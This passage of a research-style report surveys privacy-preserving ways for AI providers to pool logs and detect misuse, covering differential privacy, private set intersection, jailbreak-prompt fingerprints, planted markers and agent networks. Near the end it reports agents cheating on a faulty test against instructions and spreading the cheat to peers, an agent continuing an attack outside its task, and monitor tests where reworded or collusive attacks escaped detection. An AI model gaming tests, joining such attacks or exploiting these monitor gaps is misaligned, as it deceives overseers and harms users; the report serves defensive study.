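Razeghi tested DP-SPIN and a system modelled on Urania at ε = 1 on consumer complaints and on product and restaurant reviews. A language model rated DP-SPIN's summaries 4.67 to 5 out of 5 for faithfulness and the other system's 3.67 to 4, though the other system did as well or better on insight. Each score rests on three summaries, and the judge compared them only with the figures that each method had released, so a method lost no points for missing a topic. In a separate test, Razeghi planted a concept in a small number of records, and it seldom appeared in the published list of ten. A pool could instead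 publish every concept's noisy count with no further loss of privacy, but it would then again be counting only activities that somebody has already listed.

*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), from Google, tries to combine listed and discovered categories. A language model first turns the questions that analysts want to answer into attributes, such as a conversation's subject or purpose. The system then builds several levels of categories for each attribute. It finds some categories in the private data with a noisy threshold and asks a model to suggest others from general knowledge. Finally, it publishes an invented table whose rows have roughly the same combinations of categories as the real conversations. Analysts can query the table any number of times without using more of the privacy budget.

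On WildChat, *SHIP* was on average 12.7 percentage points more accurate than the best earlier method on questions with fixed answers, and it scored 9 points higher on open-ended ones. It is still weak on rare categories because it divides its privacy budget among all attributes and levels, which raises the threshold for new categories. With five attributes, two levels and half of a total ε of 1 used for finding categories, the threshold is about 160 conversations (at a δ of one in 100 million), so the campaign's category would appear about half of the time. Categories suggested by the model don't have to reach the threshold, so they might cover a kind of misuse before it becomes common, if the model happens to suggest it.

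Another approach is to publish artificial conversations that resemble the real ones. *DP-RFT* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a generator for such text, and *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* addresses text spread over several holders. Analysts could cluster the artificial conversations as often as they liked. But if the original proportions were kept, a million of them would include about four resembling the campaign's, too few to form a noticeable cluster.

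### Centres shared by several providers

Urania and DP-SPIN both need one trusted party that can read every conversation. Liu and colleagues mention federated learning and secure computation as possible additions but haven't tried them. Four providers could run Urania inside secure hardware. They could also compute shared centres by secure aggregation, as in the k-means scheme described earlier, and add the noise once to the combined sums. The noise would still obscure a group of 160. Updating the centres ten times on the same total privacy budget would make the noise about three times as large.

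Fixing the centres in advance from public conversations avoids that noise. Only the cluster sizes would then need protection, and at ε = 1 this would add noise of 1.4 to each size if every account contributes one conversation. With 10,000 centres, an average cluster would hold 4,000 of the pool's 40 million conversations, and its size would vary by about 63 from week to week. The campaign would raise that size by 160, or 2.5 standard deviations, and would have a 32% chance of being detected. Watching 10,000 clusters would also produce about 13 false alarms a week.

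With 400,000 centres, the average cluster would hold 100 conversations, and that count would vary by about 10. A campaign that added 160 conversations to one cluster would be unmistakable, even with an alarm level high enough to prevent nearly all false alarms. This works only if the campaign's conversations all share the same nearest centre. They may not if the misuse is new and the centres were drawn from old public chats.

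## Matching the same prompt or agent across providers

When a cluster gains 160 conversations, the four providers can see that something is happening, but not which accounts at different providers belong together. The conversations could come from 160 strangers who copied the same attack from a forum, 40 at each provider, or from 40 people who each opened an account at all four. Every count, cluster size and combined total is the same in both cases, but the providers need to fix a weakness in the first and find 40 people in the second. To tell the cases apart, they have to compare something from individual records.

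AI providers could compare account identifiers such as email addresses, codes derived from suspicious prompts, or traces of a marker that somebody planted for an agent to read. Researchers have published tests of prompt codes and planted markers, but no group of providers has announced using any of these methods.

### Comparing customer lists without showing them

Providers could swap hashes of their customers' phone numbers, but this would not keep the numbers private. A hash function always turns the same number into the same code, and nobody can run it backwards. However, a computer can hash all ten billion ten-digit numbers in minutes and look up each code in the results.

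Private set intersection (PSI) prevents this. It lets two parties find the entries that are on both of their lists while hiding the rest. *Assessing Disease Exposure Risk with Location Data* (2020), a proposal for warning people that they may have caught an infection, outlines a simple version. Between providers A and B, it would work like this:

1. A and B agree on a hash function and a large prime number. Each turns its customers' identifiers into numbers. Every later result is the remainder after division by the prime.
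2. A raises each of its numbers to a secret power and sends the results to B.
3. B raises A's results to a secret power of its own and returns them in the same order.
4. B raises its own customers' numbers to its secret power and sends those to A.
5. A raises B's results to A's secret power and compares the two lists. An identifier that both providers hold has now gone through both powers, so it gives the same final number on each list.

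Suppose the prime is 23, a shared customer's address hashes to 3, A's secret power is 4 and B's is 5. A sends 12, the remainder when 3⁴ is divided by 23, and B sends 13, the remainder for 3⁵. B raises 12 to the power 5 and A raises 13 to the power 4. Both results leave a remainder of 18, so A sees a match. If only A has a customer whose address hashes to 8, the same steps give 9, which matches nothing.

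With a prime hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to recover the hashes from these numbers. A also can't test every possible phone number without B's help, because only B can apply its secret power to each guess.

A learns which of its customers are also B's, and how long B's list is. B learns only the length of A's list. *Asymmetric Private Set Intersection with Applications to Contact Tracing* (2020) includes an option that returns A's entries in a different order, so that A learns how many match but not which. That number would be enough to distinguish the 160 strangers from the 40 people with four accounts each.

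Each provider could enter only the 440 or so accounts that showed the watched activity that week, instead of all 40 million. If a payment card links each person's accounts, a four-way comparison would find the same people as named alerts from secure hardware (the campaign's 40 people and about 25 others), and the providers would not have to trust a chip with their logs.

PSI can't stop a participant from lying about its list. *Faster Secure Comparisons with Offline Phase for Efficient Private Set Intersection* (2022) points out that a dishonest party can enter made-up records and learn whether the other party has them, and that no protocol that reveals the overlap can prevent this. For example, provider A could enter the addresses of a thousand journalists and learn which of them provider B had flagged. *DP-PSI* (2022) proposes protecting the overlap as well, but noise strong enough to hide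 whether one person is in the overlap would also hide the match the providers want.

### When one identifier changes

PSI finds only exact matches, because a hash function gives unrelated numbers for two addresses that differ by a single letter. Someone who registers with a different address and card at each provider does not appear in the overlap.

Requiring a match at all four providers would miss many people who only occasionally change cards. If each of the 40 people uses their usual card for 80% of sign-ups, only about 16 will have used it at all four providers, while about 33 will have used it at three or more. *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) studies a version of private set intersection that reveals an entry once enough participants hold it. Requiring fewer providers would also expose more uninvolved customers.

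Small differences between records, such as misspelt names, are easier to handle. *Privacy-preserving record linkage using local sensitive hash and private set intersection* (2022) combines PSI with a hash that tends to give similar records the same code. This method can't connect two identities that have nothing in common, so for those the providers would have to compare activity on the accounts.

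### Fingerprints of suspicious prompts

Gill, Isak and Dressman (2025), in *BinaryShield*, describe a system for comparing prompts. They work at Microsoft and designed it for a company whose AI services may not show each other users' prompts. When one service's defences flag a possible attack, BinaryShield turns the prompt into a fingerprint:

1. Software replaces names, account numbers and other personal details with placeholders.
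2. A model converts the redacted prompt into an embedding.
3. The program keeps only the sign of each number in the embedding, writing 1 for a positive number and 0 for any other. An embedding of 768 numbers becomes 768 bits.
4. The program flips some bits at random, a form of randomised response. Each bit keeps its true value with probability e^α/(e^α + 1), where α is a setting that the company chooses.
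5. The service sends the fingerprint to the other services, which make fingerprints of their own logged prompts in the same way.

Each receiving service then counts the positions where two fingerprints differ (the Hamming distance). If the distance is below a threshold, the service treats the prompts as related. It reports back only the number of matches.

At α = 2, each bit keeps its value 88% of the time, so about 92 of the 768 bits flip. Two fingerprints of the same prompt, each with its own noise, differ in about 161 positions, while two random 768-bit strings differ in about 384. A provider searching its own log could skip adding noise to its own fingerprints, because they never leave the company. Two fingerprints of the same prompt would then differ in about 92 positions.

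### How well the fingerprints match

Gill and colleagues used GPT-4o to vary real jailbreak prompts from a public collection. They compared BinaryShield with SimHash, an older method that gives texts similar codes if they share most of their words. When up to ten words were replaced by synonyms, both methods were nearly perfect. On full paraphrases, BinaryShield at α = 2 reached an F1 score of 0.94, compared with 0.77 for SimHash.

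That score comes from a test with equal numbers of related and unrelated pairs. BinaryShield found 95% of the related pairs, and 92% of its matches were correct, so it wrongly matched about 8% of the unrelated pairs. At the same rate, a search of one provider's ten million conversations would return more than 800,000 false matches. A stricter threshold would reduce the false matches but miss more paraphrases.

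In a second test, closer to searching a real log, Gill and colleagues mixed the attack prompts with ordinary conversations from WildChat and ranked every entry by its similarity to each attack's fingerprint. Among 100,000 entries, the right match ranked first in 79.2% of searches, compared with 85.3% for ordinary embeddings without privacy protection. It ranked in the top five in 92.9% of searches, compared with 96.5% for ordinary embeddings.

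Accuracy fell by only 1.9 percentage points between 10,000 and 100,000 entries. If it kept falling by that much with each tenfold increase, the right match would still rank first about 75% of the time among ten million entries, although nobody has tested a log of that size. A ranking always has a first entry, even if the log contains no related attack, so somebody would have to check the results.

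Stronger noise quickly makes the search useless. Gill and colleagues tested different values of α on a log of 50,000 entries. With unprotected embeddings, the search ranked the right match first 86% of the time.

| α | Share of bits flipped | Right match ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 32% | 14% |
| 1 | 27% | 44% |
| 1.25 | 22% | 62% |
| 1.5 | 18% | 73% |

These figures may not carry over to a pool of rival providers. GPT-4o wrote all the variants, every prompt was in English, and Gill and colleagues chose the matching thresholds on the same data they used for the scores. The design is for one company's services. Rivals would also have to agree on one embedding model, since codes from different models are not comparable.

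BinaryShield also can start a search only after somebody's defences flag a prompt. In the four-provider example, one flagged prompt at provider A could reveal the campaign's accounts at B, C and D if they all make similar requests, even though no count is unusually high.

### What the bit flips guarantee

The random flips do satisfy differential privacy, but α is the privacy budget for one bit, and a fingerprint has hundreds. If two prompts differ in a single bit, a given fingerprint is at most e^α times as likely to come from one as from the other. Each further bit in which they differ contributes another factor of e^α, so

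privacy loss ≤ α × (number of bits that differ)

In the worst case, two prompts differ in all 768 bits, and at α = 2 the privacy loss reaches 1,536. That is far above LinkedIn's monthly budget of 34.9, which already looks very large. Even at α = 0.1, where the search never ranked the right match first, the worst case is about 77. Keeping the whole fingerprint within ε = 1 would mean that each bit is right only 50.03% of the time, which would make the fingerprints useless for matching. Gill and colleagues used a different embedding model for the test with 100,000 entries. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) gives that model's embedding length as 3,072 numbers, so a fingerprint that used all of them would have a worst case of 6,144 at α = 2.

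Two real prompts rarely differ in every bit, but a much smaller difference is enough to tell them apart. At α = 2, a reader who knows that a fingerprint came from one of two prompts whose true codes differ in ten bits can pick the right prompt about 99.8% of the time.

A provider can therefore easily check a guess about what a rival's customer wrote by computing the code for the guessed text and seeing whether it lies close to the fingerprint. No choice of α prevents this, because a fingerprint that lets a provider recognise an attack in its own log also lets it recognise a prompt it has guessed.

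The protection weakens further if a service sends the same prompt's fingerprint repeatedly with fresh noise each time. Someone with three copies can take a majority vote on each bit, which reduces the expected number of wrong bits from 92 to about 30. Reusing the first noisy copy would avoid this.

Much of the practical protection therefore comes from redaction and sharing only flagged prompts. Gill and colleagues acknowledge that redaction can miss personal details and that automatic defences sometimes flag harmless prompts. If a provider handled 10 million ordinary conversations a week and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would send out fingerprints of 10,000 of them each week.

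### Recovering text from embeddings

A reader might be able to reconstruct the prompt even without a guess to check. Gill and colleagues argue that keeping only the signs and then flipping bits makes this practically impossible, but they did not test it, and research on ordinary embeddings gives reason for caution.

The best-known attack, vec2text, reconstructs a text from its embedding by repeated correction. One model produces a first guess. The attacker embeds that guess, and a second model revises it using the difference between its embedding and the original. Elaasar and Lopes trained this attack on current commercial embedding models and tested it on prompts of 60 to 80 characters. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, it recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts and 24.5% of general ones exactly, ignoring capitalisation and surrounding spaces. Many of the health prompts follow common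 patterns, which may have made them easier to recover.

Longer texts are harder to recover. Seputis, Li and colleagues repeated the original vec2text experiments in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025). With the best settings, the attack exactly recovered 94% of passages that were 32 tokens (word fragments) long. It recovered 8% of passages of about 81 tokens, using a different embedding model.

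They also tested a milder form of BinaryShield's rounding, which stores each number in 8 bits. On one dataset, this cut the overlap between the recovered and original text from 59.1 to 19.0 on a 100-point scale (BLEU), while searches worked as well as before. BinaryShield's single-bit rounding removes much more information. However, the attack used models trained on unrounded embeddings, and an attacker who knew about the rounding could train new models on rounded ones.

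Such preparation made a large difference in a test of random noise. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) added a step that cleans up noisy embeddings before the attack. The overlap between the recovered and original text rose from 0.19 to 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.63 for embeddings without noise. On a set of toxic prompts, the closest of the paper's datasets to what BinaryShield would share, the attack scored 0.72 despite the noise, compared with 0.81 without it.

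An attacker may not need to recover a text's exact words from its embedding. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) describes a method that needs no training for the particular embedding model. It recovered some information from more than 80% of a sample of emails from the energy company Enron. This measure is generous because GPT-4 judged the results and any leaked information counted.

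The attacks surveyed in *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) all need either access to the embedding model or a set of leaked texts with their embeddings. An outsider would have to obtain one of these, but every member of a pool would already have the model, because matching depends on it.

None of these tests covers one-bit codes with random flips, so they don't prove that anyone could recover text from BinaryShield's fingerprints. But at α = 2, each noisy bit can carry at most 0.47 bits of information about the original, or about 363 bits for the whole fingerprint. English text contains roughly one bit of information per character, so a fingerprint could in principle hold a short prompt several times over. A real fingerprint would hold less, because an embedding does not store text efficiently.

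Organisations share image-matching codes to find known abusive images without sending the images themselves. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) reports reconstructing approximate pictures from four kinds of these codes, including Microsoft's PhotoDNA. Until someone runs a similar test on BinaryShield, providers would be safer treating its fingerprints as confidential summaries of prompts than as anonymous codes.

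### Planting a marker for an agent to read

Fingerprints link one provider's log to another's, but the victim of an attack has no such log to compare. For that case, Chocron and colleagues propose letting an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, plant a marker that will end up in the right log:

1. The victim reports the agent to the authorised body, which places distinctive content where the agent will read it.
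2. The body records when the agent read the content.
3. It sends each provider a description of the marker and a narrow time window.
4. Each provider searches the sessions that were active in that window and ranks those that match. It can then warn or suspend the account, or pass the result to the authorised body for investigation.

The simplest marker is a random reference code in a support message, or an unusual file name on a server. If the agent passes it to the model unchanged, an ordinary text search finds it. In their tests, Chocron and colleagues recovered every code they had planted in a conversation or a server's response. False matches are unlikely because a long random code almost never appears by chance.

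The main uncertainty is whether the code reaches the model. An agent may first summarise a page or transcribe a phone call, and either step can alter an exact string. Each of the visible markers that Chocron and colleagues highlight survived more than 60% of the time when a language model extracted the content of web pages.

For content that changes on the way, the method uses combinations of ordinary features, such as a caller's mood and way of speaking, or a page's purpose and layout. Each of these appears in many sessions, so the authorised body picks several at random and the provider requires most of them to be present. A trained classifier looks for them in the log. The table shows the results for five planted features when the agent's operator does not interfere.

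| What the agent was doing | Features needed for a match | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging messages | 3 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Reading web pages | 4 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Reading web pages | 5 | 86.3% | 2.0% |
| Solving hacking exercises | 4 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

The messaging result is the most reliable because it had about 180,000 unmarked conversations for comparison. The hacking exercises had only 150 unmarked sessions. In the web and hacking tests, the marked texts were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made the features easier to find.

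Even a low error rate produces many false matches at a large provider. If 100,000 sessions are active during the window, a 1.5% error rate produces about 1,500. Searching for a second marker with newly chosen features would narrow the list. If errors in the two searches were independent, about 23 unrelated sessions would match both times, and the provider would still find the correct session 93% of the time.

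The method works only if the agent uses a hosted model and the provider still has the log, searches honestly, and keeps the request secret from the agent's operator. The authorised body must also be able to reach the agent. That is easy if the agent answers messages, but otherwise the body has to predict which page or server the agent will visit next. If the prediction is wrong, the search finds nothing, but it doesn't implicate anyone else.

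Since the request goes to every provider, it could also link accounts at different providers. If an agent sent the same content to models at two companies, both would find the marker, and the authorised body would learn that the two accounts are linked. Chocron and colleagues did not test this case. In the Hugging Face intrusion, a marker could have pointed to OpenAI while the attack was still under way, but only if OpenAI had searched its internal research logs as well as its customer logs.

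This approach exposes fewer people than a standing exchange of fingerprints, because providers search only for a particular marker and unrelated conversations stay where they are. But someone who abused the process could plant markers to find out which accounts belong to, say, a political group's agents. Chocron and colleagues therefore propose that providers authenticate, limit and record every request.

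### Whether the codes count as personal data

European data protection law applies to information about identifiable people, so its effect depends on whether a code still counts as such information. In September 2025, the EU's highest court ruled in a related case involving the Single Resolution Board, an EU body that deals with failing banks. The Board had collected comments from a bank's former shareholders and creditors and sent some of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte, with codes in place of names.

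According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), such pseudonymised data is not necessarily personal data in every case and for everyone. It may be personal data for the sender, who can identify the people, but not for a recipient who can't. Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) explains that the comments would have been personal data for Deloitte, the recipient, if it had held the key to the codes or could have identified who wrote them from other information.

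Rival AI providers often have such information. When PSI finds an email address on both lists, each provider can link the match to a customer it knows by name. An unmatched entry stays scrambled for the recipient, which therefore has a better case for calling it anonymous. A BinaryShield fingerprint falls between these two cases. A provider that finds a similar prompt from the same person in its own log may be able to identify the sender, but similar prompts could also come from two strangers who copied the same attack.

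The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, applied the court's approach in draft guidelines in July 2026. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that, as a result, the same dataset can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another. One of the draft's criteria applies directly to matching. According to William Fry's *The EDPB's Anonymisation Standard*, nobody should be able to link a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to a record of the same person in another dataset.

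Codes designed to reveal one person's accounts at several providers would probably fail that criterion. Failing it would not be decisive, because the draft then calls for an analysis of whether anyone could identify people in practice. The guidelines may also change following the public consultation, which ran until 30 October according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

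If the codes are personal data, providers need a lawful basis to share them, such as a legitimate interest in preventing fraud, and must share no more than that purpose requires. A search for a planted marker is easier to limit this way than a weekly comparison of customer lists, because it concerns one incident and a short period.

The sender would still have a duty to inform people even if the codes were anonymous to the recipient. The court held that the Single Resolution Board had to assess this duty from its own point of view when it collected the comments, regardless of whether Deloitte could later identify the commenters. By the same reasoning, an AI provider that planned to send fingerprints to its rivals would have to name, or at least describe, the recipients in its privacy notice before users typed the prompts.

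## Slow trends and interactions between agents

Matching can link the accounts behind a single incident, but a slow shift in use may involve no such incident. To detect the shift, providers would have to publish the same count every week, and each release weakens privacy somewhat. Patterns among agents are harder to count because the evidence is which agents read each other's work, and when. No group of AI providers has announced either kind of monitoring, so applying these methods to pooled logs is an inference from research on other data.

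### Protecting one week or a whole year

*Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation* (Dwork, Naor and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes two privacy guarantees for statistics that an organisation keeps updating. Event-level privacy hides a single event, such as one visit to a website where people check whether they have flu, while user-level privacy hides a person's whole history of visits. Event-level privacy suits the flu site, where most people would need only one visit. It does not suit search engines or, similarly, AI services, which people use repeatedly.

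Suppose the four providers publish their total every week at ε = 1, with noise of 1.4 accounts. An account that shows the watched activity every week affects all 52 releases in a year, so its privacy loss for the year can reach ε = 52. To keep the year within ε = 1, each release can use only 1/52 of the budget, and the noise rises to 74 accounts.

*Data Analytics with Differential Privacy* (2023) describes one compromise, w-event privacy, which protects everything a person does within any window of w consecutive periods.

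| Period that ε = 1 protects | Standard deviation of the weekly noise | Chance of detecting the campaign in a week | ε for an account active all year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 1.4 | 84% | 52 |
| Any 4 weeks | 5.7 | 83% | 13 |
| Any 13 weeks | 18 | 72% | 4 |
| Any 26 weeks | 37 | 32% | 2 |
| The whole year | 74 | 3% | 1 |

The table assumes Laplace noise and a false-alarm rate of 0.13%. Protecting any four weeks of a person's logs barely reduces detection power, but someone who discussed an illness with a chatbot for six months would have much weaker protection than ε = 1.

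The pool could instead count each account in at most four weeks of the year. That needs the same noise of 5.7 and keeps the whole year within ε = 1. New accounts in a campaign would still count in full, but regular users would drop out after their fourth week, so the normal total would fall during the year and no longer provide a steady baseline.

Habits weaken event-level privacy further. *Quantifying Differential Privacy in Continuous Data Release under Temporal Correlations* (2017) examines the effect of correlations between one person's data in different periods. In the extreme case, a reader knows that anyone who starts the watched activity always continues, so every later release is also evidence about the first week. After a year of weekly releases, a guarantee of ε = 1 for each week then protects the first week no better than ε = 52.

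### A one-week jump under a year's budget

With Laplace noise that protects the whole year, the weekly total has a standard deviation of about 84 instead of 40. The campaign's 160 accounts raise the total by 1.9 standard deviations. If the pool sets its alarm at 3 standard deviations and treats the noise as normally distributed, it appears to catch a one-week jump of this size about 14% of the time.

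That figure makes the pool look better than it is, because with Laplace noise the alarm would go off by mistake in about 0.5% of weeks. At the usual false-alarm rate of 0.13%, detection power is 3%, as shown in the table. No other kind of noise can do better if each release has to satisfy ε = 1/52 with δ = 0, because 160 accounts can then make an alarm at most e^(160/52), or about 22, times as likely.

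Gaussian noise works better than Laplace noise if the members accept a small δ. Laplace noise scales with the sum of an account's changes to the 52 counts, which is 52, while Gaussian noise scales with the square root of the sum of their squares, which is about 7.2. With δ = 10^-8, the textbook formula gives a standard deviation of about 44, and the jump is detected about 38% of the time. An exact calculation shows that a standard deviation of about 37 is enough, which raises the detection rate to 48%.

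Longer campaigns are easier to detect. If the 160 accounts stayed active for four weeks, the pool could average four releases and would detect the campaign about 99% of the time, even with Gaussian noise of 44.

### Publishing alarms instead of counts

Dwork, Naor and colleagues also describe a way to use less of the privacy budget when a figure seldom changes much. A program compares the current figure with the last published one, adds noise to the comparison, and publishes a new figure only if the noisy difference is large. The noise grows with the number of updates the program may publish, but only slowly with the number of periods it covers.

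A standard version of this idea, the sparse vector technique, would suit a pool that needs only an alarm. Each week the pool would announce only whether the count had passed the alarm level. For ε = 1 over the whole year, it would add noise with a standard deviation of 2.8 to the alarm level once, and fresh noise with a standard deviation of 5.7 to each week's count. Detection power would be about 83%, almost as high as with exact counts.

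The first alarm uses up the budget, even if it is false, and the chance of a false alarm during a year is about 7%. To continue, the members would have to set aside more budget or accept more noise. They would also never see figures they could use to estimate a trend.

### Running totals and the tree method

Some questions require a running total, such as how often accounts have engaged in an activity since January. Adding fresh noise to each weekly total is wasteful, because an account counted in week 1 is also counted in the next 51 totals.

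Dwork, Naor and colleagues and, independently, Chan, Shi and Song (2011), in *Private and continual release of statistics*, proposed a better method. In its standard form, now called the binary tree mechanism, it works like this for 52 weeks:

1. The program groups the weeks into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 weeks. Each week belongs to at most six blocks, one of each size.
2. When a block is complete, the program adds noise to its total once and keeps the result. Since one event can affect six blocks, each gets a sixth of the budget.
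3. To publish a running total, the program adds up the fewest blocks that cover the period. For week 13 it uses weeks 1 to 8, weeks 9 to 12 and week 13. For week 52 it uses weeks 1 to 32, 33 to 48 and 49 to 52.

Each running total in the year needs at most five blocks. The table compares this method with simpler ones for event-level privacy at ε = 1.

| Method | Largest noise with weekly releases | Largest noise with hourly releases |
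|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise on every running total | 74 | 12,400 |
| Noise on each period's count, then addition | 10 | 132 |
| Tree | 19 | 71 |

The tree therefore improves accuracy over thousands of releases, but for 52 weekly releases, adding up the noisy counts is more accurate. For long series, no private method can reduce the tree's error by more than a constant factor, even with all the data available in advance. *The Binary Tree Mechanism is Optimal for Differentially Private Continual Counting* (Bairaktari, Dahl and Larsen, 2026) proves this for δ = 0. *Tight Lower Bounds for Differentially Private Continual Counting* (Harrison and Leeman, 2026) extends the result to other values of δ and finds that Laplace noise works better for the tree when δ is very small.

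These results don't help a pool that promises user-level privacy. Bairaktari and colleagues explain that the standard problem assumes each person takes part in at most one event. *Continual Mean Estimation Under User-Level Privacy* (2022) notes that someone who contributes many times can change any answer by a large amount, which requires much more noise. An account active in all 52 weeks could change the tree's blocks by 284 in total. Hiding that account's contribution would add noise of about 700 to the running total for week 52.

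### A rise of two accounts a week

A trend is easier to detect than a jump because every week adds evidence. Suppose the pool's normal total of 1,600 accounts rises by two a week, spread evenly over the four providers. After a year it has risen by about 100, or 6%, but no single week looks unusual.

The members can fit a straight line to the 52 totals. If the weeks vary independently with standard deviation s, the standard error of the slope is

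SE = s / √(52 × (52² − 1) / 12) ≈ s / 108

With Gaussian noise that has a standard deviation of 44, s is about 59.5, so the standard error is 0.55 and a slope of 2 is 3.6 standard errors above zero. A provider working alone needs no noise, but its count rises by only half an account a week, with a standard deviation of 20, so its slope is 2.7 standard errors above zero.

| What the analysts see | Size of the trend in standard errors | Chance of detecting it after a year |
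|---|---|---|
| Exact weekly totals for the pool | 5.4 | 99% |
| Weekly totals with Gaussian noise of 44 | 3.6 | 74% |
| One provider's own exact counts | 2.7 | 38% |
| Weekly totals with Laplace noise of 74 | 2.6 | 34% |
| Only the pool's slope for the year, with noise | 5.4 | 99% |

The alarm level is 3 standard errors, and the pool's noisy releases together stay within ε = 1 for the year. With Laplace noise, the pool does slightly worse than a provider that never joined.

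A pool that can wait until December may do better to add noise only to the year's slope, as in the last row. One account can change that slope by at most 0.029, so noise of 0.04 is enough to hide it, and this is small beside the slope's ordinary standard error of 0.37. The exact weekly totals would have to stay secret until then, for example in secure hardware or split into random shares across several servers, and the members would learn nothing in the meantime.

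### How growth and new models imitate a trend

The calculation assumes that weeks are independent and the baseline is steady, and neither assumption is likely to hold in real logs. If half of each week's deviation from normal carried over into the next, the pool's result would fall from 3.6 standard errors to about 2.6, and the single provider's from 2.7 to about 1.6.

Growth is a more serious problem. If the providers gained 6% more customers over the year and nobody's behaviour changed, the count would rise by about two accounts a week. Dividing by the number of active accounts would correct for this, but the members would have to pool that commercially sensitive figure too. The corrected figure could still change, because new customers may use the models differently from old ones.

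A new model can change the count suddenly. If a release in the middle of the year added 69 accounts to every later week, the fitted line would again rise by two a week. Analysts who knew the release date could fit a separate level before and after it, but they would then have to estimate the trend within each half, which would put a rise of two a week only 1.8 standard errors from zero instead of 3.6.

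Four providers would release models on different dates, and correcting for the jump in the pooled count at each additional release would remove more of the evidence of a slow trend. Each provider could adjust its own count for its own releases before contributing it, but the others would have to trust the adjustment because secure aggregation would hide the original count.

### What a total loses about agents

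A rising total can mean that many agents have changed separately or that they are copying one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied copying directly by giving agents programming problems with one faulty test. Correct code always failed that test, so an agent could pass it only by cheating, which the instructions forbade.

In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, all running on the same OpenAI model. Over five rounds, each agent saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent cheated every time, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. When these honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with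 2% of the rest.

If a pool published only the total, readers would see the rise to 30% but not the difference between 44% and 2%. They might reasonably blame the faulty test or a change in the model. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, although nobody had shown them a cheat. The right response depends on the cause. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating in the networks reached only 12% after three rounds.

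Weekly totals also lose timing. If all five rounds took place within a week, the total would reduce the spread to one number. Daily releases would preserve more of the order, but under the same yearly privacy budget, Laplace noise would rise from 74 to 516.

Even complete records of who read what may not prove influence. If some problems led to more cheating than others, cheaters would tend to have cheating neighbours even if no agent copied another. Vaid's smaller experiments are stronger evidence of influence, because they changed only what an agent saw. One accepted cheat in a team's shared record raised cheating from 44% to 96% for the model used in the networks, and from 17% to 58% for another OpenAI model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these tests, so results from one provider's agents may not apply to another's.

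Real incidents lack such controls. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, quotes the reasoning of an agent in the Hugging Face intrusion. The agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but continued because its peers were doing it. This looks like peer influence, which a count of attacking agents would miss. But the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that agents probably found the message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. They may therefore have been unusually easy to persuade.

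### A test of reading across sessions

A system that reads whole logs keeps the order of events, but it can still miss coordination. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) presents a benchmark of attacks spread over several sessions. It has 26 attack scenarios, each of a different type, and 28 harmless ones, 14 of which resemble attacks. In a second version of the same scenarios, a Claude model reworded the suspicious sessions to look like authorised work but kept details such as file paths and web addresses.

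Azarafrooz tested three ways of reading the logs, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| What the model reads | Attacks found, original | Attacks found, reworded | Harmless lookalikes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 9 of 14 |
| The full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 of 14 |
| A selection of up to 50 messages across sessions | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 of 14 |

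One scenario involved tacit collusion, in which several agents each contribute a harmless-looking part of an attack. Both methods that read across sessions missed the attack in the original version, while the model that read each session separately flagged it. All three missed it in the reworded version. The logs fitted easily into the model's input limit, so the full-log method did not fail for lack of space.

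### Hiding one link or one agent

A pool could preserve some of this structure by publishing statistics about links between agents. For example, its operators could link agents that see each other's work and count the linked pairs in which both cheated. They would then have to decide whether differential privacy should hide a single link or a whole agent.

Removing one link changes the link count by at most 1, so at ε = 1 the noise is 1.4. Removing an agent removes all its links, which in Vaid's networks means six, and the noise rises to 8.5. The difference is larger when counting groups of three agents all linked to each other, which show how tightly a network is clustered. If no agent has more than six links, one link can belong to at most five such groups and one agent to at most 15, so the noise is 7 for removing a link and 21 for removing an agent.

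Some agents have far more than six links. If 10,000 agents read one agent's notes on a message board, hiding the author requires noise of about 14,000. The pool could cap each agent at six links, but it would then discard 9,994 of the author's links. Either way, the statistics would obscure the agent that had influenced the most others. If the pool protected only individual links, that agent would remain visible, but so would any ordinary customer whose agent was popular.

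Most published methods assume a cap on the number of links per member. *The Price of Differential Privacy under Continual Observation* (2021) mentions a method for tracking how many links members have and how often small patterns occur, provided no member has too many links. Fichtenberger, Henzinger and Upadhyay (2022) gave the first concrete error bounds for many network statistics that an organisation updates continually.

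The names of privacy guarantees can be misleading. According to *Data Analytics with Differential Privacy*, user-level privacy in a changing network protects one link, however often it appears and disappears. A provider that promised its customers "user-level privacy" in this sense would not hide a customer with many links.

### Links split between providers

A further problem with pooled logs is that two linked agents may be at different providers. If the 256 agents in one of Vaid's networks were spread at random over four providers, only about 192 of the 768 linked pairs would have both agents at the same provider. In a clustered network, about 32 of the 512 groups of three would have all three agents at the same provider.

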